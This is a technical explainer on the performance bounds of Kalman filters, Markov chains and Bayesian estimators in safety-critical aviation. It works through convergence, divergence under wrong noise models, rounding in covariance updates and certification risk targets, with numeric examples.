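# Performance guarantees for Kalman filters, Markov chains and Bayesian estimators in safety-critical aviation

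## What are these methods, and what counts as a performance bound?

Kalman filters, Markov chains and Bayesian estimators are mathematical methods that use imperfect measurements to infer quantities nobody can observe directly. Engineers call these quantities the state. On an aircraft, the state includes position, velocity and slowly drifting sensor biases. Aircraft rely on these methods to navigate, track nearby traffic and detect engine wear. A badly wrong estimate can kill people, so it is natural to want a performance bound, which is a proved limit on how far the estimate can stray from the true value, how often it can do so, or how long it takes to settle. Mathematicians have found many such bounds, but each holds only under stated assumptions, which a real aircraft in real weather may not satisfy.

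### Bayes' rule, Markov chains and the Kalman filter

Bayes' rule turns a prior, the probability of something before the data arrive, into a posterior, its probability afterwards:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

Here x is the unknown and y is the measurement. The likelihood, p(y | x), is the probability of that measurement if x were true. Dividing by p(y) makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

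Suppose that a bearing fault is present on 1 flight in 1,000, and that an engine monitor raises an alarm on 99% of flights with the fault and 2% of flights without it. Out of 100,000 flights, 100 have the fault and 99 of those trigger the alarm. Of the 99,900 healthy flights, 1,998 also trigger it. The probability of a fault given an alarm is therefore 99/2,097, or 4.7%. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the 4.7% becomes the new prior and the posterior rises to 71%. The 71% is valid only if the sensors are independent. If they share a damaged cable, the second alarm may add no information.

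A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. For example, a navigation sensor might be either healthy or degraded. Each hour, a healthy sensor degrades with probability 0.01 and a degraded one recovers with probability 0.09, whatever happened earlier. In the long run, the sensor is degraded for 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10%, of its hours. This holds for either starting state because the gap between the probability that the sensor is degraded and 10% shrinks by a tenth every hour.

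The chain's state is usually hidden. *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) treats the general problem as estimating a sequence of hidden states, each of which produces a noisy measurement. Applying Bayes' rule to the whole history solves this in principle, but every new measurement requires recalculating from the beginning. The Markov property avoids this because the future depends only on the present state, so the computer needs to carry forward only the posterior over that state. It combines this posterior with the transition probabilities to predict the next state, applies Bayes' rule when the next measurement arrives, and repeats.

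The Kalman filter applies this cycle to a continuous state, with linear equations and noise that follows a Gaussian bell curve. A mean and a covariance describe a Gaussian completely, so the filter needs only those two to represent the posterior. Suppose the motion model predicts an altitude of 1,000 m with a standard deviation of 10 m, and an altimeter with a standard deviation of 5 m reads 1,012 m. The difference of 12 m is called the innovation. The variances are 100 and 25, so the filter moves 100/125, or 80%, of the way towards the reading and estimates 1,009.6 m with a standard deviation of about 4.5 m. Multiplying the two bell curves, as Bayes' rule requires, gives the same answer. Before the next reading, the filter adds some variance for gusts and other disturbances the motion model leaves out. This added variance is the process noise Q, and the altimeter's variance of 25 is the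 measurement noise R.

The reported uncertainty of 4.5 m follows from the assumed variances alone. Had the altimeter read 1,200 m, the filter would have moved its estimate a long way and still reported 4.5 m. The measured values don't affect this uncertainty unless someone adds a separate check.

Rudolf Kalman derived the filter in 1960 from least squares, and others soon recognised it as a Bayesian method. Särkkä and Svensson note that in most applications the system is not truly random, and the model uses randomness to represent what the engineers do not know. The process noise covariance Q is therefore a modelling choice, and any performance bound that assumes a given Q depends on that choice.

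### Estimating, learning and adapting

People disagree about whether any of this is "learning". Neogi (2024) lists Bayesian inference and parameter learning as artificial intelligence techniques in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to US aviation regulators. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) quote a remark that the simplest adaptive systems resemble a "complex curve-fitting or pattern-matching mechanism". For a guarantee, the label matters less than which numbers in the method change, and when.

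The altitude example is state estimation, in which only the estimate changes. Q, R and the equations of motion stay fixed, and replaying the same measurements gives the same outputs. The filter loosely matches data against a pattern, in that it compares each measurement with the model's prediction, but it does not learn from previous flights.

In learning before service, engineers fit the parameters to recorded data and then freeze them. They might estimate R from a month of altimeter readings, or the sensor chain's 0.01 and 0.09 from maintenance records. In flight, the frozen system behaves like any fixed estimator, but its guarantee must also account for two further errors, because a finite record never gives the exact values and next year's flights may differ from the recorded ones. Neogi proposes bringing machine learning into aviation in two stages, first in design and maintenance and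 then in flight systems, and both stages keep the learning offline in this way.

A system that adapts in service keeps changing its own parameters during operation. An adaptive Kalman filter may raise its R after a run of large innovations. Its response to a given measurement then depends on earlier measurements, so today's test results may not apply next month. A controller that looks up preset values for the current airspeed is not adaptive in this sense, because someone chose all the values beforehand.

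Engineers routinely include a gyroscope's unknown bias in the state, so that the filter estimates it in flight. The filter does this with the same fixed rule it applies to altitude, although the process closely resembles learning. If the bias simply adds to the reading, ordinary linear theory still covers the result. An unknown measurement noise covariance, R, is harder to handle because R is part of the rule.

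### Where aircraft use them

A satellite navigation receiver measures the arrival times of signals from several satellites. It typically converts them into position and velocity with an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter that replaces the curved geometry with a straight-line approximation. In inertial navigation, a computer adds up accelerometer and gyroscope readings to get velocity and position. The readings contain small biases that also add up, so the error grows with time. Särkkä and Svensson describe how combining the two helps. The inertial sensors smooth out the short-term fluctuations of GPS, GPS corrects the inertial biases, and the vehicle can keep navigating on inertial data when the receiver loses its fix. The Apollo 11 lunar module combined inertial and other sensors in a similar way in 1969.

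Terrain navigation comes closest to pattern matching in the everyday sense, because the aircraft compares the profile of the ground below with a stored map. In a thesis on the subject, Bergman used particle filters, which represent the posterior by weighted sample points and so can keep several candidate positions at once. They performed as well as an older method that computes the posterior on a grid.

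In traffic tracking, a radar measures angles and distances, and a filter uses them to estimate the position and velocity of another aircraft. When several aircraft fly close together, the tracker must also decide which echo came from which aircraft. Bergman developed a Markov chain Monte Carlo method for a difficult version of this problem. The method moves at random among the possible assignments, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability. The Markov chain here is a computational tool, not a model of the aircraft, and the concern is whether it has run long enough.

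Collision avoidance uses Markov chains to model encounters between aircraft. In the ACAS X family of systems, the transition probabilities depend on the advisory the pilot receives, and designers compute beforehand which advisory has the lowest expected cost in each situation. Health monitoring of engines and other systems combines all of these ideas, since wear is a hidden state that changes slowly and can be inferred only from temperatures, pressures and vibration.

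### Kinds of guarantee

Convergence concerns whether an estimate settles and how fast. In the two-state chain, if the sensor starts out degraded, its probability of being degraded comes within one percentage point of the long-run value after 43 hours. This is a mixing time, the number of steps a chain needs to come within a stated distance of its long-run distribution. For a filter, convergence concerns how quickly a bad initial guess stops affecting the estimate. A converged estimate can still be wrong. If an altimeter always reads 30 m high and the filter's model omits that bias, the altitude estimate in level flight will quickly settle about 30 m too high.

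Error bounds differ greatly in strength. An average bound limits a quantity such as the mean squared error over many flights. A tail bound limits the probability of a large error. For example, under the Gaussian model above, the altitude error exceeds 13.4 m in about one case in 370. A worst-case bound limits the error without using probabilities. If the altimeter's error never exceeds 15 m, a reading of 1,012 m places the aircraft between 997 m and 1,027 m, but someone has to justify the assumption that the error never exceeds 15 m.

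Whether a bound limits error from below or above also matters. Bergman compared his filters with the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower bound on the mean squared error attainable in a given problem. This is useful to a designer, who can stop refining a filter once its error comes close to the bound. But it doesn't protect passengers, because their safety depends on an upper bound on the error.

Performance can also be measured for the whole function, which can fail even when the estimator works. For example, a tracker may follow an intruder accurately while the advisory reaches the pilot too late. A function can also stay safe while its service is unavailable. EGNOS is the European system that broadcasts corrections and warnings for GPS through geostationary satellites. In October 2023, solar and geomagnetic disturbances made some of its landing guidance unavailable for limited periods in the south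 and north of Europe. According to the European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024), no dangerous error went without a warning. A guarantee about safety would therefore have been met on those days, but a guarantee about availability would not.

Two further distinctions apply to all of these. An asymptotic result describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, while a finite-sample bound holds for a stated amount. Suppose that engineers want to estimate the hourly probability of degradation for the two-state sensor. By the law of large numbers, the observed frequency eventually approaches the true probability, but the engineers can't use this to decide when to stop collecting data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard finite-sample bound, the frequency in n independent trials differs from the true probability by more than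 ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With 100,000 sensor-hours and ε = 0.005, that probability is at most 1.4%. The engineers can act on that number, though an error margin of 0.005 is half of the 0.01 they are trying to measure.

Bounds also differ in whether they depend on a model. The filter's 4.5 m figure holds if the motion is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and Q and R are correct. Hoeffding's inequality does not require a particular value of the unknown probability, but it does require independent trials from a process that stays the same. "Model-free" bounds still rest on some assumptions, which are worth checking.

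### The numbers aviation asks for

The best-known target for large aeroplanes is in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on showing that a design is safe. A failure condition that would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The figure for the next category down, "hazardous", is 10⁻⁷.

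The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour dates from the 1960s, when British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That set the limit for all systems together at one per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each condition. The FAA does not treat meeting this limit as sufficient by itself. As a rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable it looks, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not outweigh experience that the failure can happen.

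The European Union lists the navigation requirements that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, sets for several operations. The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds this limit without a timely warning.

| Operation | 95% error, horizontal / vertical | Alert limit, horizontal / vertical | Permitted integrity risk | Time to alert |
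|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route and terminal | 740 m / none | 1,850 m / none | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 15 s |
| Non-precision approach | 220 m / none | 556 m / none | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10 s |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 16 m / 20 m | 40 m / 50 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 10 s |
| Category I precision approach | 16 m / 4–6 m | 40 m / 10–35 m | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 6 s |

An aircraft cannot measure its position error in flight, so its receiver computes a bound on the error, called the protection level, and compares it with the alert limit.

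The 95% column describes ordinary performance and sets no limit on errors in the other 5% of cases. That 5% is 250,000 times the risk permitted on an approach. Meeting the 95% requirement would not be enough by itself even if errors were perfectly Gaussian. If 95% of vertical errors fell within APV-I's 20 m limit, about one in a million would exceed 50 m, which is five times too many unless warnings catch them.

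Real systems are more accurate than required. The European Space Agency (ESA) lists a 95% vertical error of 4 m for EGNOS approaches. If the errors follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 2.04 m, and an error of 35 m would practically never occur. Suppose one approach in 10,000 suffers an undetected fault that widens the standard deviation to 20 m. The root-mean-square error rises only from 2.04 m to 2.05 m, which would be easy to miss in a performance report, but the probability of exceeding 35 m rises to 8 in a million, forty times the permitted risk.

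By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error of size k or more is at most the mean squared error divided by k², whatever the distribution of errors. For a root-mean-square error of 2.04 m and a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷, k is about 4.6 km, whereas assuming a Gaussian distribution gives 10.6 m. No proof can reduce the 4.6 km figure without a further assumption, because an instrument that is perfect except for one error of that size in every five million approaches has the same root-mean-square error.

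## What does a Kalman filter guarantee when its model is right?

A Kalman filter's model is right when the motion and sensors are linear, Q and R are the true noise covariances, and the noise at each step is uncorrelated with the noise at every other step. The filter then has the smallest mean squared error of any linear method, and the covariance it reports is the true covariance of its error. If the sensors and noise meet two further conditions, the covariance settles to a fixed value and the effect of a bad initial guess shrinks geometrically. These guarantees describe averages, so bounding a one-in-ten-million error also requires an assumption about the shape of the noise distribution. Implementing the equations in flight software requires some care with rounding.

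### The equations

The filter assumes a model with two lines, one for the motion and one for the sensors:

x(next) = F x + w

y = H x + v

The matrix F carries the state x from one time step to the next, and H converts the state into what the sensors should read. The random disturbances w and v have mean zero and covariances Q and R. The filter keeps an estimate x̂ and a covariance matrix P. The diagonal of P holds the error variance of each state component, and the other entries describe how those errors vary together. A superscript minus marks a value predicted before the new measurement arrives.

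Predict:

x̂⁻ = F x̂

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

Update:

K = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K (y − H x̂⁻)

P = (I − K H) P⁻

Here ᵀ means the transpose of a matrix, ⁻¹ its inverse, and I the identity matrix. The bracketed term y − H x̂⁻ is the innovation, and the gain K sets how far the innovation moves each component of the estimate.

Evangelidis and Parker, in *Quantitative Verification of Kalman Filters*, work through a small example. An object moves along a line, and a sensor measures its position with an error variance of 0.01 m² but does not measure its velocity. The filter starts with position and velocity estimates of zero, each with a variance of 10. One second later, the sensor reads 10 m. The predicted position variance is now 20.008, because the uncertainty in velocity has added to the uncertainty in position, and the covariance between position and velocity is 10.013. The gain is 0.9995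 for position and 0.5002 for velocity, so the filter moves its estimates to 9.995 m and 5.00 m/s, close to the true values of 10 m and 5 m/s.

The filter estimates velocity entirely from the covariance, since an object farther along than predicted is probably moving faster. This reading lowers the velocity variance from 10.03 to 5.02. A second reading one second later would lower it to 0.028, a standard deviation of 17 cm/s.

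### Minimum variance

The gain is the one that minimises the corrected variance. In the altitude example from the first section, the predicted variance was 100 and the altimeter's was 25. For any gain K, the variance after the update is

(1 − K)² P⁻ + K² R

The first term is the prediction error that remains, and the second is the sensor noise that the update adds. A gain of 0.5 gives an error variance of 31.25, and a gain of 1 gives 25. The minimum is 20, at K = 0.8, which is the gain the filter used. The matrix version minimises the sum of the variances in the same way. Kalman proved the stronger result that no linear combination of the whole measurement history gives a smaller error than the filter, even though the filter stores only the latest estimate.

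The measurement y appears in only one of the five equations, the one for x̂, which is why the altimeter's reading had no effect on the reported 4.5 m. Combining the other equations gives a recursion for the predicted covariance alone, which engineers call the Riccati equation:

P⁻(next) = F P⁻ Fᵀ − F P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹ H P⁻ Fᵀ + Q

The first term carries the old uncertainty forward, the second subtracts the uncertainty that the measurement removes, and Q adds the uncertainty from the new disturbance. An engineer who knows the sensors and the route can run this recursion before take-off to find the accuracy the filter will report at every moment of the flight. This is convenient for design, but it also means that P describes the average over all the flights the model could produce and contains no information about how the current one is going.

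### Convergence in the simplest case

Take a single quantity that drifts by a random amount at each step, and a sensor that measures it directly. Let F = H = 1 and Q = R = 1, with distances in metres. The Riccati equation becomes

P⁻(next) = P⁻ / (P⁻ + 1) + 1

Two very different starting values lead to the same variance within five steps.

| Step | Predicted variance, starting at 100 | Predicted variance, starting at 0 |
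|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.990 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.666 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 1.625 | 1.600 |
| 4 | 1.619 | 1.615 |
| 5 | 1.618 | 1.618 |

The limit solves P² = P + 1, so it is the golden ratio, 1.618. The gain is then 1.618/2.618, or 0.618, and the corrected variance is also 0.618. Each update multiplies the existing error by 1 − 0.618, or 0.382, so an initial error of 1 km contributes less than half a metre after eight steps. New drift and sensor noise arrive at every step, so the total error settles to a standard deviation of 0.79 m instead of vanishing.

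*Error Analysis for the Linear Feedback Particle Filter* (2017) states the general theorem for a continuous-time filter. If the system is detectable and stabilizable, the covariance approaches the same limit from any starting covariance, and its distance from that limit is at most a constant times e^(−2λt). The mean squared gap between two filters that start from different estimates and process the same measurements shrinks at the same rate. Here λ is the slowest decay rate of the settled filter, which an engineer can calculate from the model. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it gives a rate of convergence but not a time by which the filter is ready to use. The table gives that time for the random walk.

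### Detectability and a heading error in straight flight

Detectability is a condition on the sensors. *Large-time behavior and accuracy of the Mean-Field Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026) describes it roughly as having observations strong enough to compensate for instability in the motion. Observability is a stricter condition, which requires the measurements over time to determine every component of the state. A detectable system may have a component that no measurement reveals, provided errors in it die out on their own, as an instrument's warm-up transient does.

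Heading is harder to estimate. *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (2026) shows that when an aircraft navigates with accelerometers, gyroscopes and GPS position fixes, no sequence of fixes can reveal an error of, say, 1° in its computed heading while it flies at constant velocity. The accelerometers then measure only the upward force that balances gravity. A heading error is a rotation about the vertical, which leaves a vertical force unchanged, so the computer predicts the same positions with the wrong heading as with the right one.

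If the aircraft now accelerates horizontally at 2 m/s², the computer assigns about 0.035 m/s² of that acceleration to the wrong direction. The predicted position is wrong by 1.7 m after 10 seconds and 7 m after 20, and the GPS fixes begin to correct the heading. The tutorial's exact requirement is that the forces the accelerometers measure point in at least two different directions during the period considered.

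Between turns, gyroscope noise makes heading errors wander rather than die out. On a long straight leg the system is therefore not even detectable, and the heading variance grows until the aircraft manoeuvres or another sensor measures the heading. If the model is correct, the filter's computed variance matches this growth. The optimality guarantee still holds, although the best available heading estimate may be poor.

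### Why a filter needs process noise

Stabilizability requires process noise to reach every part of the state whose errors don't die out by themselves. Without that noise, the gain can fall to zero. For example, a sensor bias that is exactly constant has Q = 0. If its prior variance and R are both 1, then after k measurements the variance is 1/(k + 1), and the initial error has also shrunk to 1/(k + 1) of its original size. The error still goes to zero, but the filter corrects it more and more slowly. If the prior variance is zero instead, the covariance and the gain are zero from the start. The covariance has converged, but the filter never corrects any error in its initial guess.

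Much of the older theory concerns convergence of the covariance, which differs from convergence of the error. Rawlings, Quah and Müller (2026), in *On asymptotic stability of the time-varying Kalman filter for unstabilizable linear systems*, make this distinction precise. They prove that in a fixed linear system an initial error dies out if and only if the system is detectable and the prior variance is nonzero along every direction of the state that neither decays nor receives process noise. *Observability and nonlinear filtering* (2007) reached a similar conclusion, that the filter does not need stabilizability if its prior does not exclude any starting state that could occur.

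This weaker form of convergence is fragile, though. Rawlings and colleagues take the constant bias with Q = 0 and add an unmodeled disturbance of size 1/√(k + 2) at step k. The error grows without limit, even though the disturbance shrinks to zero, the measurements are perfect and the initial estimate is exact. Solving the recursion shows that it grows as about two thirds of √k. After 10,000 steps the error is about 67, while the filter's computed standard deviation is 0.01.

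The random-walk filter performs much better because the effect of old errors decays geometrically. A disturbance that never exceeds d at any step adds at most 1.62d to the error in its prediction. This is a good reason to give a sensor bias a small positive Q even when the manufacturer describes the bias as constant.

F and H change as a real aircraft turns and as satellites rise and set, so the covariance has no single limit. Deyst and Price (1968), in *Conditions for Asymptotic Stability of the Discrete, Minimum Variance, Linear, Estimator*, gave the classic discrete-time stability theorem for such systems, under strong observability and controllability assumptions. Controllability is a stricter condition than stabilizability. According to Rawlings and colleagues, Anderson and Moore obtained exponential forgetting in 1981 from uniform versions of detectability and stabilizability.

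"Uniform" here means, roughly, that every time window of some fixed length must supply at least a fixed minimum of information. For heading, the window must be longer than the longest straight leg, and the longer the window, the slower the forgetting that the theorem guarantees. The original proof contained an error, which Deyst (1973) corrected five years later in *Correction to "Conditions for asymptotic stability of the discrete minimum-variance linear estimator"*, using new bounds on the Riccati equation.

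### What needs Gaussian noise

The first section's claim that the estimate and covariance describe the whole posterior requires Gaussian noise, but none of the other results above do. Uhlmann and Julier (2022), in *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter*, call the belief that the filter requires Gaussian noise one of the most common misconceptions about it. Its guarantees on linear systems depend on the means and covariances of the errors, not on the shape of their distributions.

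Without Gaussian noise, however, the filter is only the best *linear* estimator, and a nonlinear one may be much more accurate. Suppose the sensor in the random-walk example occasionally gives a reading that is wrong by 100 m. The filter's gain is 0.618 for every reading, so the error moves its estimate by 62 m, whereas a method that discards implausible readings would hardly change its estimate.

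The Gaussian assumption matters most for the probability of large errors. If the noise and the initial error are Gaussian, the estimation error is exactly Gaussian with covariance P, which determines the probability of an error of any size. An error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations with probability 10⁻⁷. If only the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality requires a bound of 3,162 standard deviations to guarantee a probability of at most 10⁻⁷. If the error distribution is also assumed to have a single peak at zero, Gauss's inequality reduces that bound only to 2,108.

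Hard limits on the noise give a much stronger guarantee. In the random-walk example, if the drift at each step never exceeds W and the sensor error never exceeds V, the settled filter's error never exceeds 0.618W + V once the initial error has died away. With both limits at 3 m, that bound is 4.9 m, compared with 4.2 m for the Gaussian error at a probability of 10⁻⁷. The 4.9 m bound holds even if the disturbances are not random and always push in the worst direction. It follows from the same geometric forgetting as the convergence result, with each disturbance's contribution multiplied by 0.382 at every step. The weakness is that someone must show that a sensor with a typical error of 1 m can never be wrong by more than 3 m.

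### A simulation check of the covariance

Engineers can use simulation to check directly whether P is the true error covariance. They generate many artificial histories from the model, run the filter on each, and compare the spread of the actual errors with the spread given by P.

*Kalman Filtering Based Flight Management System Modeling for AAM Aircraft* (Kandoria and Samyal, 2026) does this for a filter meant to help plan the flights of air taxis and similar aircraft. The filter models how a flight-management system, the computer that steers an aircraft along its planned route, gradually removes deviations from the plan. It is not used for onboard navigation. The filter uses the planned position in place of a measurement and assumes less measurement noise as the aircraft approaches each waypoint.

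The test used 500 simulations at each of five levels of acceleration noise, with the highest level 20 times the lowest. At the lowest level, the filter predicted a position error of 32.1 m and the simulations gave 33.5 m. At the highest, the filter predicted 56.6 m and the simulations gave 58.4 m. The ratio of predicted to simulated error ranged from 0.96 to 1.02, and all five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the simulated values.

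This is decent evidence that the covariance code is correct. A programming mistake that made the reported error 20% too small would almost certainly have shown up. But the simulated aircraft obeyed exactly the F, H, Q and R that the filter used, so the theory predicts this agreement, and the result would be equally good if none of those matrices resembled a real aircraft. The result also concerns the typical size of the error rather than how often large errors occur. Even if none of the 500 runs at one noise level had exceeded some limit, the true probability of exceeding it could still be about 0.6%.

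Kandoria and Samyal also compared predicted and actual arrival times on 36 real airline flights. The actual time fell within two predicted standard deviations on 31 of them, or 86.1%, compared with 95.4% for a Gaussian. The one-standard-deviation intervals were too wide, containing 77.8% of flights compared with an expected 68.3%. A model can therefore overestimate the spread of typical errors and still underestimate large ones. Events such as rerouting and air traffic control delays probably caused the large errors. The filter's model doesn't include such events, so no simulation drawn from it could have included them either.

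### Rounding and the covariance matrix

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but a flight computer rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. The covariance matrix P is the most vulnerable to rounding errors. It must be symmetric, because the covariance of position with velocity equals that of velocity with position. It must also be positive definite, meaning every combination of state components has a positive variance. Rounding can destroy both properties, mainly in the update P = (I − K H) P⁻, where the computer may subtract nearly equal numbers.

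The position-and-velocity example shows how easily this happens. Round its gain to three decimal places, so that 0.9995 becomes 1.000 and 0.5002 becomes 0.500, and compute the corrected covariance:

| Entry of P | Exact | Ordinary update, rounded gain | Joseph form, rounded gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position variance | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Position with velocity | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| Velocity with position | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0050 |
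| Velocity variance | 5.0171 | 5.0188 | 5.0171 |

The ordinary update gives a matrix that is no longer symmetric and has zero position variance, as if the position were known exactly. The filter may then ignore necessary measurements. Different rounding can even make a variance negative, which is meaningless.

The last column uses a formula named after Peter Joseph:

P = (I − K H) P⁻ (I − K H)ᵀ + K R Kᵀ

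This is the matrix version of (1 − K)² P⁻ + K² R, the variance that results from *any* gain. A slightly wrong gain does little harm, because the formula gives the variance for the gain the filter actually used, and that variance barely changes near its minimum. Both terms are also symmetric and non-negative by construction. This form requires more arithmetic, and Evangelidis and Parker note that even it is not completely immune to rounding.

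Square-root filters go further by storing a matrix C with P = C Cᵀ and updating C directly. Even with rounding errors in C, the product C Cᵀ cannot represent a negative variance, just as the square of a real number cannot be negative. The method also doubles the effective precision. If the largest and smallest variances in P differ by a factor of 10⁸, the corresponding factor for C is only 10⁴, which fits within the roughly seven digits of single-precision arithmetic. Engineers developed these filters in the 1960s for computers with short word lengths. A popular variant, the U-D filter, writes P as U D Uᵀ, with U triangular and D diagonal, and avoids computing square roots.

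### Verifying the filter code

Evangelidis and Parker built a tool to check such implementations systematically. It builds a finite Markov chain from the filter's code, a model of the moving object and a chosen number of decimal places. Each state of the chain contains the true position and velocity, the measurement, the filter's estimate and its covariance. To keep the chain finite, the tool replaces the continuous noise with a few possible values. The program PRISM then computes the exact probability that a stated property holds along every path.

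The ordinary, square-root and U-D versions of the filter were tested on a two-component model for up to 20 steps. With three decimal places, the ordinary filter's covariance stayed positive definite for three steps but had zero probability of remaining so for four or more. The square-root and U-D filters kept a valid covariance throughout with probability one. With four to six decimal places, all three versions passed.

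A valid covariance can still be inaccurate. When the filters worked with five or six decimal places, the condition number of P (the ratio of its largest to its smallest variance over all directions) settled at 3.87. With three decimal places, the U-D filter's covariance still passed the validity test, but its condition number settled at 2.19, more than 40% too low. The square-root filter's condition number was within about 3% of the correct value.

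All the probabilities in this test were zero or one because the covariance follows the Riccati equation, which doesn't depend on the measurements, so it goes wrong on every path or on none. For this property, a single run of the covariance equations would have given the same answer without a Markov chain of about a million states. A probabilistic model is useful for quantities that depend on the data, such as the innovations, but replacing continuous noise with a few discrete values matters more there. An average based on squared innovations over eight steps came to 3.27 with two noise values, 3.55 with four and 3.92 with six, so it was still changing at the finest setting. Over the same range, the time to build the model rose from 0.1 to 375 seconds.

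An inertial navigation filter commonly has fifteen or more state components and runs for hours, which is far too much for a method that enumerates every path. The covariance part of the check scales much better. Engineers can run the flight code's covariance equations for a whole planned route, at the flight processor's precision, and test at each step whether P is still symmetric and positive definite. They would need to repeat this for different routes and satellite outages, but not for different noise samples.

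## What happens to the guarantee when the model is wrong?

A Kalman filter reports the same covariance whether or not its model is right. If the model is wrong, the actual error may be somewhat larger than reported, or it may grow without limit while the reported error shrinks towards zero. Engineers can calculate the actual error covariance exactly if they know the true noise covariances. If they know only upper limits on the noise covariances, they can still make the reported covariance a valid upper bound. Usually they are unsure of both the true values and the limits, and the filter's own data can only partly reduce that uncertainty.

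### Divergence

Engineers say a filter diverges when its actual error grows far beyond the standard deviation it reports. Suppose a filter estimates altitude from an altimeter whose error has a standard deviation of 5 m, and its model treats the altitude as constant, with Q = 0. With no useful prior, its estimate is the average of all the readings so far. If the aircraft is actually climbing 0.1 m between readings, then after 1,000 readings it has climbed about 100 m and the estimate lags 50 m behind, but the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.16 m.

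The latest innovations are around 50 m, ten times the altimeter's standard deviation, which is plenty of evidence of the climb. But the covariance equations don't use the readings, so the gain has still fallen to 1/1,000, and the next reading will move the estimate by about 5 cm.

Engineers ran into this problem early in spaceflight. The starting position and velocity of a spacecraft coasting under known gravity completely determine its path, so leaving out process noise seemed natural. Sherman (1965), in *Study to Investigate the Stability in Orbit Determination*, pointed out that without process noise, basic orbit determination usually lacks complete controllability, one of Kalman's conditions for stability. The model also omits small forces that act on real spacecraft. For a trip to Mars of about 200 days, Nishimura (1970), in *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, lists solar pressure,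 meteoroid impacts and fuel leaks.

The usual remedy is to raise Q. With Q = 1 m² in the altitude example, the gain settles at 0.18, the lag falls from 50 m to 0.45 m, and the reported standard deviation is 2.1 m, well above the lag. However, raising Q makes the estimate noisier when the aircraft really is flying level.

Raising Q works here because the climb adds the same amount at every step. It fails in an example from *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering* (Hagar, 1973), where one spacecraft approaches another and the filter assumes a constant closing speed. Unless the line between them is exactly horizontal, the difference in gravity makes the true speed change exponentially. With Q = 0, the gain goes to zero and the estimate diverges. A positive Q keeps the gain above zero, but the error made at each step keeps growing, so Q only delays the divergence. Fitzgerald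 (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, likewise found that assuming more process noise may or may not cure divergence.

A wrong Q can cause divergence even when the equations of motion are right. The constant-bias filter in the previous section has Q = 0, so it diverges if the bias drifts at random. With a drift variance of 0.01 per step and R = 1, the actual standard deviation of the error after 10,000 readings is about 5.8, but the filter reports 0.01. *On the Effects of Modeling Errors on Distributed Continuous-time Filtering* (2024) proves a similar result for networks of filters that share their estimates. If some component of the state neither grows nor decays by itself, and the model wrongly gives it no process noise, the actual error covariance can go to infinity while the reported one converges.

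### The actual error under wrong Q and R

If F and H are correct, one more pair of equations gives the actual covariance. The filter computes its gain K from the assumed Q and R as before. The error then evolves under the true noise:

P_true⁻ = F P_true Fᵀ + Q_true

P_true = (I − K H) P_true⁻ (I − K H)ᵀ + K R_true Kᵀ

The second line is the Joseph form, which is valid for any gain, including one computed from the wrong noise. Heffes published this kind of analysis in 1966, and Schlee, Standish and Toda published a study of divergence in 1967. Price's *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter* (1968) extended the recursion to wrong dynamics and gave conditions under which the actual covariance stays bounded.

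Take the random-walk filter from the previous section, which assumes Q = R = 1 and settles at a gain of 0.618 and a reported variance of 0.618. Setting P_true equal from one step to the next gives

P_true = [(1 − K)² Q_true + K² R_true] / [1 − (1 − K)²]

With Q_true = R_true = 1, this gives an error variance of 0.618, which matches the filter's reported variance. If the true measurement variance is 4, it gives 1.96, so the actual standard deviation is 1.40 m, compared with a reported 0.79 m. A limit set at 5.33 reported standard deviations, or 4.19 m, is then only 2.99 actual standard deviations out. The error exceeds that limit in about three cases in a thousand, instead of the intended one in ten million.

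The estimate itself is only slightly less accurate. A filter with the correct R = 4 would achieve a variance of 1.56, and the wrong filter's standard deviation is only 12% larger. *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026) gives an exact formula for the extra variance from using a wrong gain in one update, which is the square of the gain error multiplied by the true innovation variance. Here the best gain for the update would have been 0.425, so the extra variance is 0.193² × 6.96, or 0.26. Because the gain error is squared, moderate tuning mistakes reduce accuracy only slightly. The error in the reported covariance is not limited in this way, so a filter can track well in trials and still report a variance that is far too small.

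Overstating the noise is safer. Nishimura proves that if the assumed initial covariance, Q and R are all at least as large as the true ones, the reported covariance is never smaller than the actual one. The proof subtracts the two recursions and shows that every term in the difference is non-negative. If the filter assumes R = 4 when the truth is 1, it reports a variance of 1.56 and has an actual variance of 0.83. The best attainable is 0.62, so the safe report costs some accuracy. (Overbounding, discussed in the section on navigation integrity, applies a similar idea to whole error distributions.)

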